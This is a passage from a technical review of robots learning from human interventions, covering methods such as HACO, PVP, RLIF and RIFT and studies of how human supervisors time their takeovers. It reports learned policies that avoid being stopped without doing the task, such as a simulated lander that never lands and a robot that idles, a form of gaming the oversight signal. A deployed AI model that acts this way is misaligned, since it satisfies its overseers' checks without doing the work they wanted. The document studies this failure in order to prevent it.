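In training, Kahn and colleagues assumed that a disengaged robot stays disengaged whatever it does next. In a ten-step plan, a disengagement that is certain to happen at step three therefore costs 8, and one at step nine costs 2. A later disengagement always costs less, and the robot gets no credit for the human's steering.

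The training data covered 17.4 km and 1,926 disengagements. On 2.3 km of new pavement, the robot travelled an average of 87.5 metres between disengagements. A policy trained by behavioural cloning averaged 13.4 metres, and the reinforcement learning method of Kendall and colleagues, which gives a reward of −1 per disengagement and 0 otherwise, averaged 2.0. The 2.0 figure is weak evidence about penalties in general, because Kahn and colleagues had to rebuild the method from other people's code and train it on a fixed dataset, without the exploration it was designed for. RLIF learns from the same kind of −1 signal under more favourable conditions.

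LAND also improved with use. After Kahn and colleagues added data from a new 1.3 km stretch, the distance between disengagements on that same stretch rose from 101.2 to 218.3 metres. Part of the gain may come from familiarity with the place.

Kahn and colleagues argue that a robot that avoids disengagement will perform the desired task, without needing a description of it. In their experiments this was close to true by construction. There were no junctions, so they set α to 0 and the robot minimised only disengagements. But it controlled only its heading, so it couldn't avoid disengagements by parking, as the car with the flat cost did in HACO.

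### Thresholds instead of a price

Expert Intervention Learning, the method of Spencer and colleagues, assigns no cost to a takeover. It only uses the threshold B to separate acceptable actions from bad ones, and the score at one step doesn't depend on the scores of later steps. Good driving after a takeover therefore can't improve the score of the swerve that led to it, so training never favors provoking a takeover. The threshold also limits how much the car can learn when the expert doesn't intervene. Once an acceptable action scores below B, the lack of intervention gives the car no reason to prefer a safer one.

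The method needs little human effort. In Spencer and colleagues' driving tests, it learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples of human control, which took about one minute. But it marks a fixed window of 15 steps before each takeover as bad, so it can mislabel steps. If the mistake came 5 steps before the takeover, the method also marks 10 earlier, possibly harmless steps as bad. If the mistake came 25 steps before, the method still labels it "good enough".

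One reviewer of the conference paper asked how much such mislabelling would harm learning, and whether the window could adapt to each expert's habits. Another doubted that real people would take over as soon as the robot leaves the acceptable region, since they are inconsistent and their idea of acceptable changes over time. A third raised a problem with the condition that the expert's action must score best. If an expert passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, one example requires left to score better than right and the next requires the opposite, so no score can satisfy both.

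### Labelling the two actions directly

Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), the method of Peng and colleagues, keeps HACO's idea of ranking the human's action above the agent's but drops the separate takeover cost. It gives the two actions fixed target values, +1 for the human's and −1 for the one that the human overrode. The critic minimises

I · ([Q(s, a_h) − 1]² + [Q(s, a_n) + 1]²) + [Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′)]²

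If the critic currently gives the human's braking a score of 0.2 and the agent's acceleration a score of 0.4, the first part of the loss is 0.64 + 1.96 = 2.6. Training raises the braking score and lowers the acceleration score. The second part of the loss spreads the values to the rest of the drive, including the steps where the human did nothing.

The failed scheme used +1 and −1 as rewards, but here they are values. The critic can assign a value of −1 to an action that the car never carried out, because this requires no next state. A value label also stays at 1 however long the human drives, whereas rewards add up, so an endless takeover at +1 per step would be worth 100 with γ = 0.99.

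PVP's −1 still has a different effect from HACO's cost. It trains the car not to repeat the rejected action, but doesn't directly train it to avoid situations where people have had to take over. This is because the second part of the loss passes back the value of the best action in the next state. Once the critic scores the human's action in that state at about +1, the step that led there gets a value close to γ rather than a penalty.

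In the keyboard test, the car trained with PVP succeeded in 85.7% of episodes, after a human had driven for 37% of the training steps. Without the second part of the loss, success fell to 22%, so most of the benefit depended on spreading the labels beyond the takeovers. In CARLA, another driving simulator, success fell from 73% to 33% when Peng and colleagues stopped drawing equal numbers of samples from the human's driving and the agent's. Takeovers become rare as the car improves, so without this balance, samples of the agent's driving far outnumber samples of the human's.

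Five students also rated how relaxed they felt while training a car with each method, on a scale from 1 to 5. PVP scored 4.7 and HACO 2.3. HACO's policy picks its actions partly at random, and the resulting jitter was tiring to supervise. Fatigue matters because PVP assumes the person pays attention throughout and always demonstrates the right action.

Peng and colleagues also prove a limit on how often unwanted actions occur during training. Counted with discounting, their total is at most

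(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

where κ is the share of steps on which the human lets an unwanted action pass, ε is the human's own error rate and ψ is the intervention rate. With κ and ε both at 1%, ψ at 30% and γ at 0.99, the limit is 1.3. Bringing the intervention rate down to zero lowers it only to 1.0, because the unwanted actions that the human misses remain. If κ meanwhile doubles to 2%, the limit rises to 2.0 even though nobody intervenes any more.

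*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) applied the method to real robots. Its version, PVP4Real, adds a behavioural cloning loss, so the policy is trained both to choose high-value actions and to copy the human's actions during takeovers. A four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot learned from scratch in 15 minutes, including about 7 minutes of human supervision. One robot had to drive down a corridor using only colour and depth images, and both had to follow a walking person.

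A robot that had merely learned to stand still would have failed the corridor tests. In the emergency-stop test, the robot had to halt when a person stepped in front of it and move on after the person left. PVP4Real succeeded in all 20 trials, while a policy trained by behavioural cloning on the same amount of human data succeeded in 60%. With moving obstacles, PVP4Real succeeded in 90% of trials and the cloned policy in 45%. The cloned policy also made unnecessary emergency stops, although its training contained no penalty. Needless stopping therefore isn't always a sign that a robot has learned to avoid interventions.

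Peng and colleagues compared PVP4Real only with behavioural cloning on the real robots, so it is unclear how much the −1 labels contributed. They compared it with HACO and Expert Intervention Learning only in MetaDrive, where it completed more of the task with fewer interventions. The supervisor in MetaDrive was a trained driving program that took over whenever its own probability of choosing the agent's action was below 5%, so slow reactions and lapses of attention did not affect the result.

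## Can a robot learn a task from interventions alone?

HACO and PVP both evaluate the robot's action by comparing it with what the human did instead. RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues, doesn't compare the two actions. Its only reward is a penalty when the supervisor steps in, so the robot has to learn about the task mainly from the timing of the interventions.

### One penalty per intervention

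At each time step t, RLIF sets the reward for the step just before it:

r(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) = −1 if the supervisor intervenes at step t, and 0 otherwise

The supervisor may then steer for a few steps or hand control straight back, and may intervene several times in one episode. The program stores every step, whoever was in control, and keeps retraining the policy on all the data collected so far. Luo and colleagues chose RLPD, an existing off-policy method. RLPD trains several critics at once, updates them many times for each new step of experience, and can start from earlier recordings. They changed only the rewards in its data.

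Suppose a robot arm tilts a peg, the peg jams, and the supervisor takes over a few steps later. As in HACO, the critic passes the penalty for the intervention back to the tilt. If a straighter approach leads to no intervention, its value is 0, and training shifts the policy towards it. The robot doesn't have to copy how the supervisor frees the peg.

No policy can score above 0, and a policy that the supervisor never interrupts scores exactly 0. The supervisor's own steering also earns 0, so it adds no value to the mistake that prompted it, whereas in HACO without the takeover cost it did. The size of the penalty hardly matters, because there is no task reward to weigh it against. It does matter when the robot also has a task reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), a larger penalty made a simulated running robot safer but lowered its return.

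### What the timing has to reveal

RLIF can only work if supervisors tend to step in when the robot acts badly. Luo and colleagues express this assumption as a "value-based" model of the supervisor, who has a policy π_exp for steering and a separate value function Q_ref for judging. In state s, the supervisor intervenes with probability β if

Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ

and with probability 1 − β otherwise. Here π(s) is the robot's action and δ is how much worse than the supervisor's own action it may be. With β at 0.95, the value used in the experiments, the supervisor overlooks 5% of the bad actions and interrupts 5% of the acceptable ones.

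Luo and colleagues then prove a limit on how bad the learned policy can be. Let V be the expected discounted total of the true task reward, which RLIF never observes. V\* is its value under the best possible policy, V_exp under the policy the supervisor steers with, and V_ref under the policy the supervisor judges by. For a policy that does as well as possible on the intervention penalty,

V\* − V_RLIF ≤ min(V\* − V_ref, V\* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

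where ε measures how often the learned policy disagrees with the supervisor's two policies. In other words, the learned policy is at most slightly worse than the better of those two, and the last term says how much "slightly" is. The corresponding bound for DAgger has V\* − V_exp in place of the minimum, because DAgger learns only from the supervisor's steering.

For example, suppose γ is 0.99 and the best policy is worth 100, the judging policy 95 and the steering policy 90. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.5, the last term is 5. RLIF is then at most 10 points below the best policy, and DAgger at most 15. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. A smaller upper bound on the loss doesn't prove a smaller loss, although they give a one-state example in which each method's loss equals its bound.

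The theorem's advantage over DAgger also can't be very large. The proof assumes that the supervisor would never interrupt their own steering policy, so V_exp must be within δ/(1 − γ) of V_ref, or 10 points in the example. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a supervisor who judges well but steers very badly, who would benefit most from RLIF.

The last term can also grow large enough to make the bound useless. Suppose finishing a task earns a single reward of 1, with γ again at 0.99. Waiting for one step delays the reward, which lowers the value by at most 0.01. If δ is 0.01, waiting never counts as a bad action, so the robot can wait at every step and never finish. The bound allows this because, with ε = 1, the last term is 0.01/0.01 = 1, the entire value of the task.

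### Good judges who steer badly

Luo and colleagues first tested RLIF on a 6 × 6 grid, where the agent had to follow a particular route from one corner to the opposite corner. After 20 rounds of five supervised attempts each, the learned policy followed the route from start to goal, although its estimated values differed from the true ones.

Luo and colleagues then moved on to three harder simulated tasks. In one, a robot hand had to turn a pen to a target orientation. In the other two, a two-legged robot and a one-legged robot had to move forward. The supervisors were programs they had trained to different levels of skill. The pen score is the percentage of successful attempts, while a score of 100 for the legged robots corresponds to an optimal expert.

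| Task | Supervisor's own level | RLIF, value-based interventions | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 |
| Pen | about 40 | 80.9 | 34.1 | 60.0 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Two-legged robot | about 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 |
| Two-legged robot | about 70 | 99.7 | 75.6 | 44.8 |
| Two-legged robot | about 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
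| One-legged robot | about 110 | 109.2 | 93.8 | 80.3 |
| One-legged robot | about 40 | 108.4 | 103.9 | 40.7 |
| One-legged robot | about 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |

With value-based interventions, RLIF beat HG-DAgger in every row of the results, and by the widest margins when the supervisor was weak. However, a version of HG-DAgger with random takeovers beat RLIF on the two-legged robot with the strongest supervisor, scoring 112.7. Copying a very weak supervisor did harm, as HG-DAgger with the weakest supervisor on each task scored below behavioural cloning on the initial demonstrations. Behavioural cloning scored 54.1 on the pen, 44.5 on the two-legged robot and 64.8 on the one-legged one.

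Random interventions carry no information about mistakes, yet some of the scores in that column are high. A likely reason is that new takeovers follow only the robot's own steps, so the supervisor's steps mostly go unpenalized and the critic still learns to prefer them. Consistent with this, scores on the two-legged robot fell from 106.5 to 19.1 as the supervisor's own level fell. RLIF with random timing may therefore be an indirect form of imitation.

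The weak supervisors in the value-based column were weak only at controlling the robot. On the two-legged robot, even the supervisor at level 20 decided when to intervene using a value function from an expert at level 110. When Luo and colleagues replaced that value function with one from an expert at level 60, the learner's score fell from 102.9 to 66.8. With one from an expert at level 10, it fell to 33.6. So RLIF can learn from a supervisor who controls the robot poorly, but the supervisor still needs to judge well when to intervene. HG-DAgger's supervisor instead took over whenever the robot's action differed too much from its own, so the two methods in the table differ in supervision as well as training.

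The results also depended on the learning method. Luo and colleagues gave the same kind of intervention labels to IQL, a reinforcement learning method designed for fixed datasets. With value-based interventions, IQL averaged 43.3 on the pen task, 38.5 on the two-legged robot and 26.9 on the one-legged robot, while RLIF with RLPD averaged 77.8, 103.8 and 108.5.

### Twenty minutes on a real arm

To see whether a person's timing would be good enough, Luo and colleagues had a human operator supervise a robot arm with seven joints. The arm learned from two cameras mounted near its gripper. One task was to push a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. The other was to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open. It is hard to program a reward for the cloth task because the program would have to track the cloth's shape.

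Each attempt lasted at most five seconds, with ten actions per second. The operator took over by touching a 3D mouse. RLIF succeeded in all 20 peg trials after six rounds of practice, which took 20 minutes including resets and computation. After seven rounds, it unfolded the cloth in 19 of 20 trials.

The operator intervened whenever the arm seemed to be performing poorly, which presumably included hovering without approaching the hole. If so, the arm could not reliably avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

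The arm did not learn from interventions alone, however. Its data began with five imperfect demonstrations of the task. In simulation, the data began with 10 to 50 expert demonstrations, all labelled with a reward of 0, the highest that RLIF can give. The critic therefore had examples of the task done without a penalty before the first intervention. The experiments show that a robot that starts with a rough idea of a task can learn to do it reliably from interventions, without any task reward, if the supervisor objects to the right things.

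### The policies that nobody stops

A policy that avoids every intervention may still fail to do the task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) analyses how many different policies avoid intervention under a given supervisor, and how much those policies differ in quality. The supervisor can only press an emergency stop, and does so with probability φ(s, a) when the robot takes action a in state s.

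The analysis describes a policy by where it spends its time. The occupancy measure of a policy π is

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

This is the share of time, with later steps counting for less, that the robot spends in state s taking action a. The shares add up to 1. The policy's intervention cost is then a weighted sum:

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a), summed over all states and actions

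If policies can choose randomly between actions, the occupancy measures of all possible policies form a polytope, a flat-sided shape that usually has many more than three dimensions. Because the cost is a weighted sum, the lowest-cost policies always make up a whole face of this shape, which may be a corner, an edge or something larger. Pronovost and colleagues call it the minimal-intervention face.

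For example, a robot might have to carry a cup of coffee to a table. At the counter, it can wait, carry the cup carefully or rush. Carrying the cup carefully takes one step, after which the robot rests beside the delivered cup and earns a task reward of 1 per step. Rushing spills the coffee and leaves the robot beside the spill permanently. The supervisor presses the stop button only if the robot rushes. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first step has 0.1 of the total discounted weight and all later steps together have 0.9.

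| Policy | Where the time goes | Intervention cost | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 0.1 carrying, 0.9 beside the delivered cup | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wait | 1.0 waiting at the counter | 0 | 0 |
| Rush | 0.1 rushing, 0.9 beside the spill | 0.1 | 0 |

These policies are the corners of a triangle. The minimal-intervention face is the edge between "carry" and "wait", which includes every mixture of the two, such as a robot that tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to set off. Under RLIF's rewards, the robot that delivers the coffee and the robot that never moves both score 0, and the robot that rushes scores −1.

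Informativeness is how tightly the supervisor's interventions narrow down the policies that solve the task. Pronovost and colleagues measure it by the largest difference in true task reward between any two policies on the face. The smaller the difference, the more informative the interventions. In the coffee example the difference is 0.9, the largest possible, because the supervisor's use of the stop button doesn't distinguish success from failure or effort from idleness. If the supervisor also stops the robot for waiting, the cost of "wait" rises to 1, the face shrinks to the single corner "carry", and the difference falls to 0, so a robot that only avoids interventions has to deliver the coffee.

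Pronovost and colleagues describe two extremes. If the supervisor intervenes on every action that differs from the best policy's, the interventions rule out all other policies, but if the supervisor objects only to one action in one state, they rule out very few. Real supervisors fall somewhere in between.

The face can exclude actions that no supervisor ever objects to directly. A supervisor may let a car speed towards a wall until it is too late to brake, when an intervention is certain. No policy on the face then includes speeding. The face also depends on the robot's body. The pavement robot of Kahn and colleagues couldn't park, so no policy on its face stood still.

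### How the learner chooses among them

On the edge between carrying and waiting, the intervention penalty favours neither, so some other part of the training must determine which the robot learns. RLIF, like HACO, includes an entropy bonus that rewards varied actions. Pronovost and colleagues prove that as this bonus shrinks towards zero, RLIF becomes equivalent to training on only the permitted actions, with a task reward of zero. The proof requires that at least one policy avoids interventions entirely. The learner then picks the policy with the most varied behaviour among those that do.

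In the coffee example, this choice favours waiting. The robot has two permitted actions at the counter but can only rest once it has delivered the cup, so it collects more of the entropy bonus by staying at the counter. The best policy by this standard waits on about five steps out of six. If an evaluator then always takes the policy's most likely action, as Pronovost and colleagues did in their tests, the robot never leaves the counter. Strengthening the entropy bonus does not fix this, because too strong a bonus can push the policy back into actions that trigger interventions.

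Pronovost and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for choosing a policy on the face, such as taking the most energetic one, can be right for every task. If the face contains at least two different occupancy measures, there is a task reward under which the rule's pick is not the best on the face. This is because any other point on the face must differ from the chosen one in how much time it gives to some action in some state. A reward for that action in that state, or a penalty if the chosen policy takes it more often, makes the other policy better.

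One owner might want the coffee robot to carry the coffee, and another might want it to stand by until called. If both stop the robot only when it rushes, their interventions won't distinguish them, and a rule that picks "carry" will be wrong for the second owner.

The proposition covers every task reward, including very odd ones, so it doesn't imply that all rules are equally good in practice. A preference for making progress would suit most jobs people give to robots, but that preference is information about the task and has to come from somewhere other than the interventions.

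When interventions are informative enough, the choice of rule makes little difference. If no two policies on the face differ by more than some amount in true reward, any rule that picks from the face comes within that amount of the best policy there. This agrees with the theorem of Luo and colleagues, who model a supervisor that objects, in every state, to any action that falls short by more than δ. Such supervision is demanding and informative when δ is small. They also prove in an appendix that the set of policies that avoid interventions grows with δ, although the lemma is worded the wrong way round.

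### The spacecraft that never lands

Pronovost and colleagues tested these predictions on Lunar Lander, a standard simulated task in which a small spacecraft must land on a pad. They plotted the flights of an optimal policy and marked a region of height and speed combinations that it never reached. Their supervisor, a program, stopped the lander whenever it entered this region, where it was descending too fast near the ground.

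A lander can avoid these stops by landing gently or by staying away from the ground. RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, a clear case of task avoidance. Its intervention rate was low, but it didn't land. Separate training runs with the same supervisor produced visibly different flights, as expected if many policies share the top score. RIFT, which the same paper proposes as a remedy, learned to land with the same supervisor.

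With other supervisors, the lander could avoid interventions and still make serious mistakes. When the stop rule covered only horizontal movement, even the lander trained with RIFT sometimes flew into the ground, because crashing did not trigger an intervention.

In another set of tests, the supervisor could object in any state. It pressed the stop button when

Q\*(s, π\*(s)) − Q\*(s, a) > B

that is, when the robot's action was worse than the best action by more than a threshold B. Pronovost and colleagues set B to 1, 3 and 5 for high, medium and low informativeness. RLIF did well with the strict threshold and got worse as the threshold loosened.

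The supervisor applies the tolerance of 5 points to each action separately, so it never presses the button during forty actions that each lose 5 points. Together those actions lose 200 points, which is the minimum score for a successful landing.

The pattern was similar with two simulated walking and running robots. The running robot trained with RLIF bounced up and down and moved forward slowly, while the one trained with RIFT ran faster. A robot can therefore partly avoid a task, making some progress but having no incentive to make more.

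These experiments are consistent with the successes on the real arm because the setups differed. Pronovost and colleagues used no human supervisors, and their version of RLIF learned from emergency stops without takeovers. It started from a policy cloned from demonstrations, but nothing in its reward kept it close to that policy. The real arm had a human operator who could respond to anything that looked wrong, including a lack of progress, and who also showed the arm what to do.

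### Late stops and missed stops

Informative supervision also has to arrive on time. In another Lunar Lander test, Pronovost and colleagues delayed every stop by a fixed number of steps. The lander kept flying during the delay, so the penalty fell on a later action that might have been harmless.

| Delay in steps | RLIF success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.27 |
| 12 | 0.44 |
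| 16 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.35 |
| 32 | 0.01 |
| 64 | 0.02 |

The differences between delays of 4 and 20 steps are within the margin of error, but the collapse at 32 steps is not. At the simulator's 50 steps per second, 32 steps last about two thirds of a second, which is not slow for a person who has to notice a problem and react. The same delay would cover only six or seven steps on Luo and colleagues' arm, which may be one reason a human's timing was good enough there. RIFT's success rate stayed at about 0.99 at every delay.

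Missed interventions did less damage. When the program randomly left out 90% of the required stops, RLIF's success rate was 0.45, compared with 0.66 without noise. It was 0.53 at 95% and 0.20 at 99%, with wide margins of error throughout. Unneeded stops produced no clear trend either. If the supervisor randomly misses a share p of the stops, the average penalty for a bad action falls from 1 to 1 − p but doesn't move to a different action, so bad actions still score worse than good ones.

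This reasoning holds only if the supervisor misses errors at random. If a supervisor never notices one kind of error, φ is 0 for that error, and the minimal-intervention face includes both policies that make the error and policies that don't.

Ending the attempt at each stop, as Kendall and colleagues did with the Twizy, can teach a robot to avoid being stopped even without a penalty. In one test, Pronovost and colleagues set the intervention penalty to zero and rewarded the lander only for staying close to its prior policy, but treated each stop as the end of all future reward. The intervention rate still fell, and the success rate collapsed, because avoiding stops outweighed the reward for flying as before. Their own method also ends the attempt at a stop, but to prevent this problem, its critic includes the estimated value of the next state, as if the flight had continued.

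### Task avoidance with people at the button

Task avoidance has also appeared in an experiment where people decided when to intervene. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had human operators supervise a simulated arm that was learning to open a cabinet door. When an operator intervened, a trained program supplied the corrective movements.

RLIF with its original rewards at first performed about as well as a version that also received a reward for opening the door, but its performance dropped sharply after about 3,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues explain that it was learning mainly to avoid interventions and had nothing to direct it towards the goal. They considered the original an unfair baseline, so they used the version with the success reward for their other comparisons.

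The set-up may have made avoidance easier. Operators could start at most five interventions in each 50-step attempt, so after the fifth the arm could do anything, or nothing, without further penalty. The experiment also covered only one task. But early progress followed by decline is what we would expect from the geometric analysis. At first, avoiding interventions and doing the task require much the same improvements. Once the arm has stopped making the mistakes that people object to, the penalty no longer trains it to move towards the door.

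A robot that fails to learn isn't always avoiding the task, though. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested RLIF with four human supervisors on two simulated tasks. RLIF failed to learn either task within the 8,000 and 12,000 steps allowed, but so did a method that had the task reward.

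## When do people intervene, and what do they miss?

In most of the simulated experiments above, the supervisor was a program that followed a rule its designers had written. Studies of people supervising robots and automated cars show that people depart from such rules in several ways.

### What people did when a robot got stuck

For their Q-OIL paper, Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people who already knew how to control robots remotely. Each person supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks by reinforcement learning, and used a 3D mouse to take over. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 steps, and people controlled about 40,000 of them.

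To judge these steps, the researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task. Its critic estimated how promising a situation s is, V\*(s), and how good it is to take action a there, Q\*(s, a). The only reward came at the end of the task, so V\* rises as the robot gets closer to finishing.

The gap between the robot's action and the best available action was hardly larger just before a takeover than at other times, but V\* had usually flattened or fallen over the preceding steps. People apparently reacted to a stretch without progress rather than to a single bad action, and this held for every participant and task. The instructions may have contributed, because participants were told to intervene when the arm was failing or making too little progress.

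Suppose a gripper hovers beside a can until the supervisor loses patience and intervenes. RLIF puts the −1 on the last hovering step, which was no worse than the ones before it. The critic then passes the penalty back to the earlier hovering, as it should, but also to the approach that brought the gripper to the can, which was not a mistake. Still, a supervisor who objects to hovering gives the robot a reason to get on with the task. The proofs of Pronovost and colleagues don't directly cover a supervisor who loses patience, because they assume that the chance of an intervention depends only on the current state and action.

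The corrections were often clumsy. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by dividing the number of steps needed to finish after it by the number needed after the best action, so an action that leads to success in 30 steps when the best leads there in 20 scores 1.5. Corrections averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 for human demonstrations, and about 30% of takeovers left the robot further from success than before. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. PVP always labels the human's action +1 and the overridden one −1, so with these supervisors it would often have ranked the worse action higher.

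In the states where people had corrected the robot, the finished policy tended to choose different actions from theirs, with values at least as high. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute this to different strategies, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right, since people and finished policies both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. Clumsy corrections could also explain part of the difference. If strategies do differ, a supervisor who expects a grasp from the left may interrupt a good one from the right, and a penalty for being interrupted would then discourage that grasp.

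### Three models of the decision to step in

RLIF's value-gap rule compares the robot's action with the supervisor's only in the current state, and Luo and colleagues warned that real people may not intervene this way.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, add what the person expects the robot to do and how much effort it takes to intervene. A person can't see the robot's next action in advance, so they have to act on a prediction. They are likely to step in if the robot is moving fast towards a glass jar on the edge of a worktop, and less likely if the jar is plastic. The probability of an intervention in state s is

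P(s) = Σ π_h(a|s) · Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c), summed over the person's possible actions a

Here π_h(a|s) is the probability that the person would choose action a, E[Q(s, a′)] is the average value of the actions they expect from the robot, and the constant c is the effort of intervening. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability, which makes this a probit model. If the person's action has a value of 3, the robot's expected action has a value of 1, and c is 1, the probability of intervening is Φ(1), or about 84%. If c is 3, it falls to Φ(−1), or about 16%.

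MILE trains one network for the person's policy, which the robot then uses, and another for the person's expectations. It adjusts both until the predicted interventions match the real ones, so it also learns from the steps where nobody intervened. It uses no intervention penalty.

When ten people supervised a real robot arm fitting a block into a hole, the model predicted their interventions better than an ordinary neural network did, and better than always guessing that nobody would intervene. In simulation, MILE matched or beat HG-DAgger, RLIF, IWR and Sirius, but the simulated supervisor followed MILE's own formula, which gave it an advantage.

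People usually let an error pass when correcting it would be more trouble than the error itself, so methods that penalise interventions leave such errors unpenalised. Stiffer or more awkward controls would therefore lower the intervention rate without making the robot any better.

Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model looks only at the current state, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover. The model that Teegavarapu and colleagues propose looks back k steps:

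P(intervention at step t) = α if V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ, and β otherwise

The values of k and δ that best fit the recorded interventions were 9 and −0.158, with α at about 0.60 and β at about 0.38.

The negative threshold doesn't quite fit the paper's description of people responding to stalled progress. If a robot stands still, V\* doesn't change, so the model assigns the lower probability of intervention. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot 50 steps from finishing has a value of about 0.61. To cross the threshold within nine steps, it would have to end up about 80 steps from finishing, perhaps by dropping the object. The fitted model therefore predicts interventions mainly after setbacks, and the evidence that people respond to stalling comes more from the recorded values. It remains unclear how reliably people would penalise a robot that merely waits.

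The progress model was better than the alternatives at predicting interventions held out from the fitting, though none did well. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that really happened, and recall is the share of real interventions that the model predicted.

| Model of the supervisor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the observed rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Value of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
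| Progress over recent steps | 17.5% | 60.6% |

A rough model can still be good enough for comparing training methods. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six training methods by final success rate in the trials with four human supervisors mentioned earlier. Their progress model put all six in the same order, a rank correlation of 1.0. The other two models produced different rankings. The one based on the current action favoured HG-DAgger, and the one with random interventions favoured a method that adds human corrections to the data for reinforcement learning.

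Six methods can be ordered in 720 ways, so perfect agreement by chance is unlikely, but the test is still small. Two of the methods were versions of Q-OIL, the paper's own method, which rewards intervention steps instead of penalising them. Two others, including RLIF, failed to learn with real people, so their relative order may depend on very small differences.

### People are stricter with a competent robot

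In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a real robot arm as it placed coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts. Without help, the competent version would have succeeded in 75% of them and the incompetent version in 25%. The robot followed a script, but the participants believed that it was learning from them and that its successes would earn them extra pay.

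Wang and colleagues found that people missed 2.8% of a competent robot's failures, compared with 11.3% of an incompetent robot's. The researchers had expected people to trust the competent robot and let more of its errors pass. People also needlessly corrected 9.8% of the competent robot's good attempts, compared with 2.0% of the incompetent one's. When the robots took direct paths, people stepped in about 0.8 seconds earlier for the competent one. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

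These averages imply that about 23% of the corrections to the competent robot interrupted an attempt that would have succeeded, compared with under 1% for the incompetent robot. Penalising the robot for corrections would therefore have punished good behaviour much more often when the robot was competent. If the same happens as a single robot improves, its intervention rate could level off while its errors continue to fall. The study doesn't test this, because each participant saw only one level of competence.

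A lack of intervention was weaker evidence of success with the incompetent robot. By the same arithmetic, about a quarter of its uncorrected attempts failed, compared with about 1% for the competent robot. The paper reports 4.1% for the incompetent robot and 7.1% for the competent one, which is inconsistent with its other numbers. It also advises researchers to be especially wary of treating a lack of intervention as approval when the robot is competent, but its miss rates don't support that advice.

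### Slow errors get late reactions

Trained test drivers can react quickly to an alarm. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed reports from road trials in California, including 652 system failures in Google and Mercedes-Benz cars. Drivers took control an average of 0.83 seconds after the car alerted them. That figure doesn't include the time it takes to notice a problem, and a robot in training usually gives no warning of its mistakes.

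*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) measured how quickly people take over when no alarm sounds. Twenty people watched a simulated car drive around bends until the steering went slightly wrong, which they had to notice and correct by taking over. The researchers varied how long the car would take to leave the road if nobody acted. For every extra second available, people took about 0.64 seconds longer to react. According to a line fitted to the data, they reacted after about 1.1 seconds when they had 2.2 seconds, and after about 4.2 seconds when they had 7.1.

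One explanation is that people respond to error accumulated over time, so they take longer to react to a small one. This would fit the Q-OIL finding that people respond to a stretch of behaviour.

The delay is a problem for methods that look back over a fixed period. Sirius discards about two seconds of robot actions before each takeover. That would cover the sudden failure but leave more than half of the 4.2-second drift in the data, as if the supervisor had approved it. A longer window would discard more good driving before sudden failures. Adjusting the window to each operator wouldn't solve this either, because each person's reaction times varied more from trial to trial than the averages varied between people.

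RLIF has no fixed window, but its discount factor weakens the penalty for slow errors. At ten steps per second and γ = 0.99, the action that started the sudden failure would receive about 90% of the penalty, and the action that started the slow drift would receive about 66%. With γ = 0.9, they would receive about 35% and 1%.

The participants expected failures and practised on dozens of them, and the car left the road in only 0.25% of trials. Mole and colleagues estimate that if surprise slowed people's reactions by one second, the car would leave its lane in more than 75% of the failures they modelled on ordinary bends.

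### Long watches

People's attention also declines as they monitor automation. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) found that people detected far fewer hazards, and reacted more slowly, as a 40-minute simulated drive went on. In a follow-up described by Rice University (2019), 60 people watched for cars stopped dangerously at junctions, which they had been told the automation couldn't detect. They got at best about 88% right in the first ten minutes, and accuracy then dropped by 7 to 21 percent over the drive.

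According to the review *Underload on the Road*, most of the decline in vigilance during monitoring tasks happens in the first 15 minutes, and a decline is more likely when the events to watch for are rare and the task demands little. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* describes a comparison of four production cars in which vigilance fell further when the car steered and controlled its speed than when people drove themselves. In the simulator study *Mind the road*, however, neither time nor automation had a significant overall effect on how fast people responded to hazards, although responses slowed slightly during automated driving.

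Most of these people were passengers with little to do, whereas someone training a clumsy robot may have to intervene every few seconds. But as the robot improves, the supervisor's job becomes more like the passengers'. The share of mistakes that go unnoticed could then rise while the intervention rate falls. The rare mistakes that remain late in training would be the most likely to go unpenalized.

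### Watching an obstacle and waiting for the car to react

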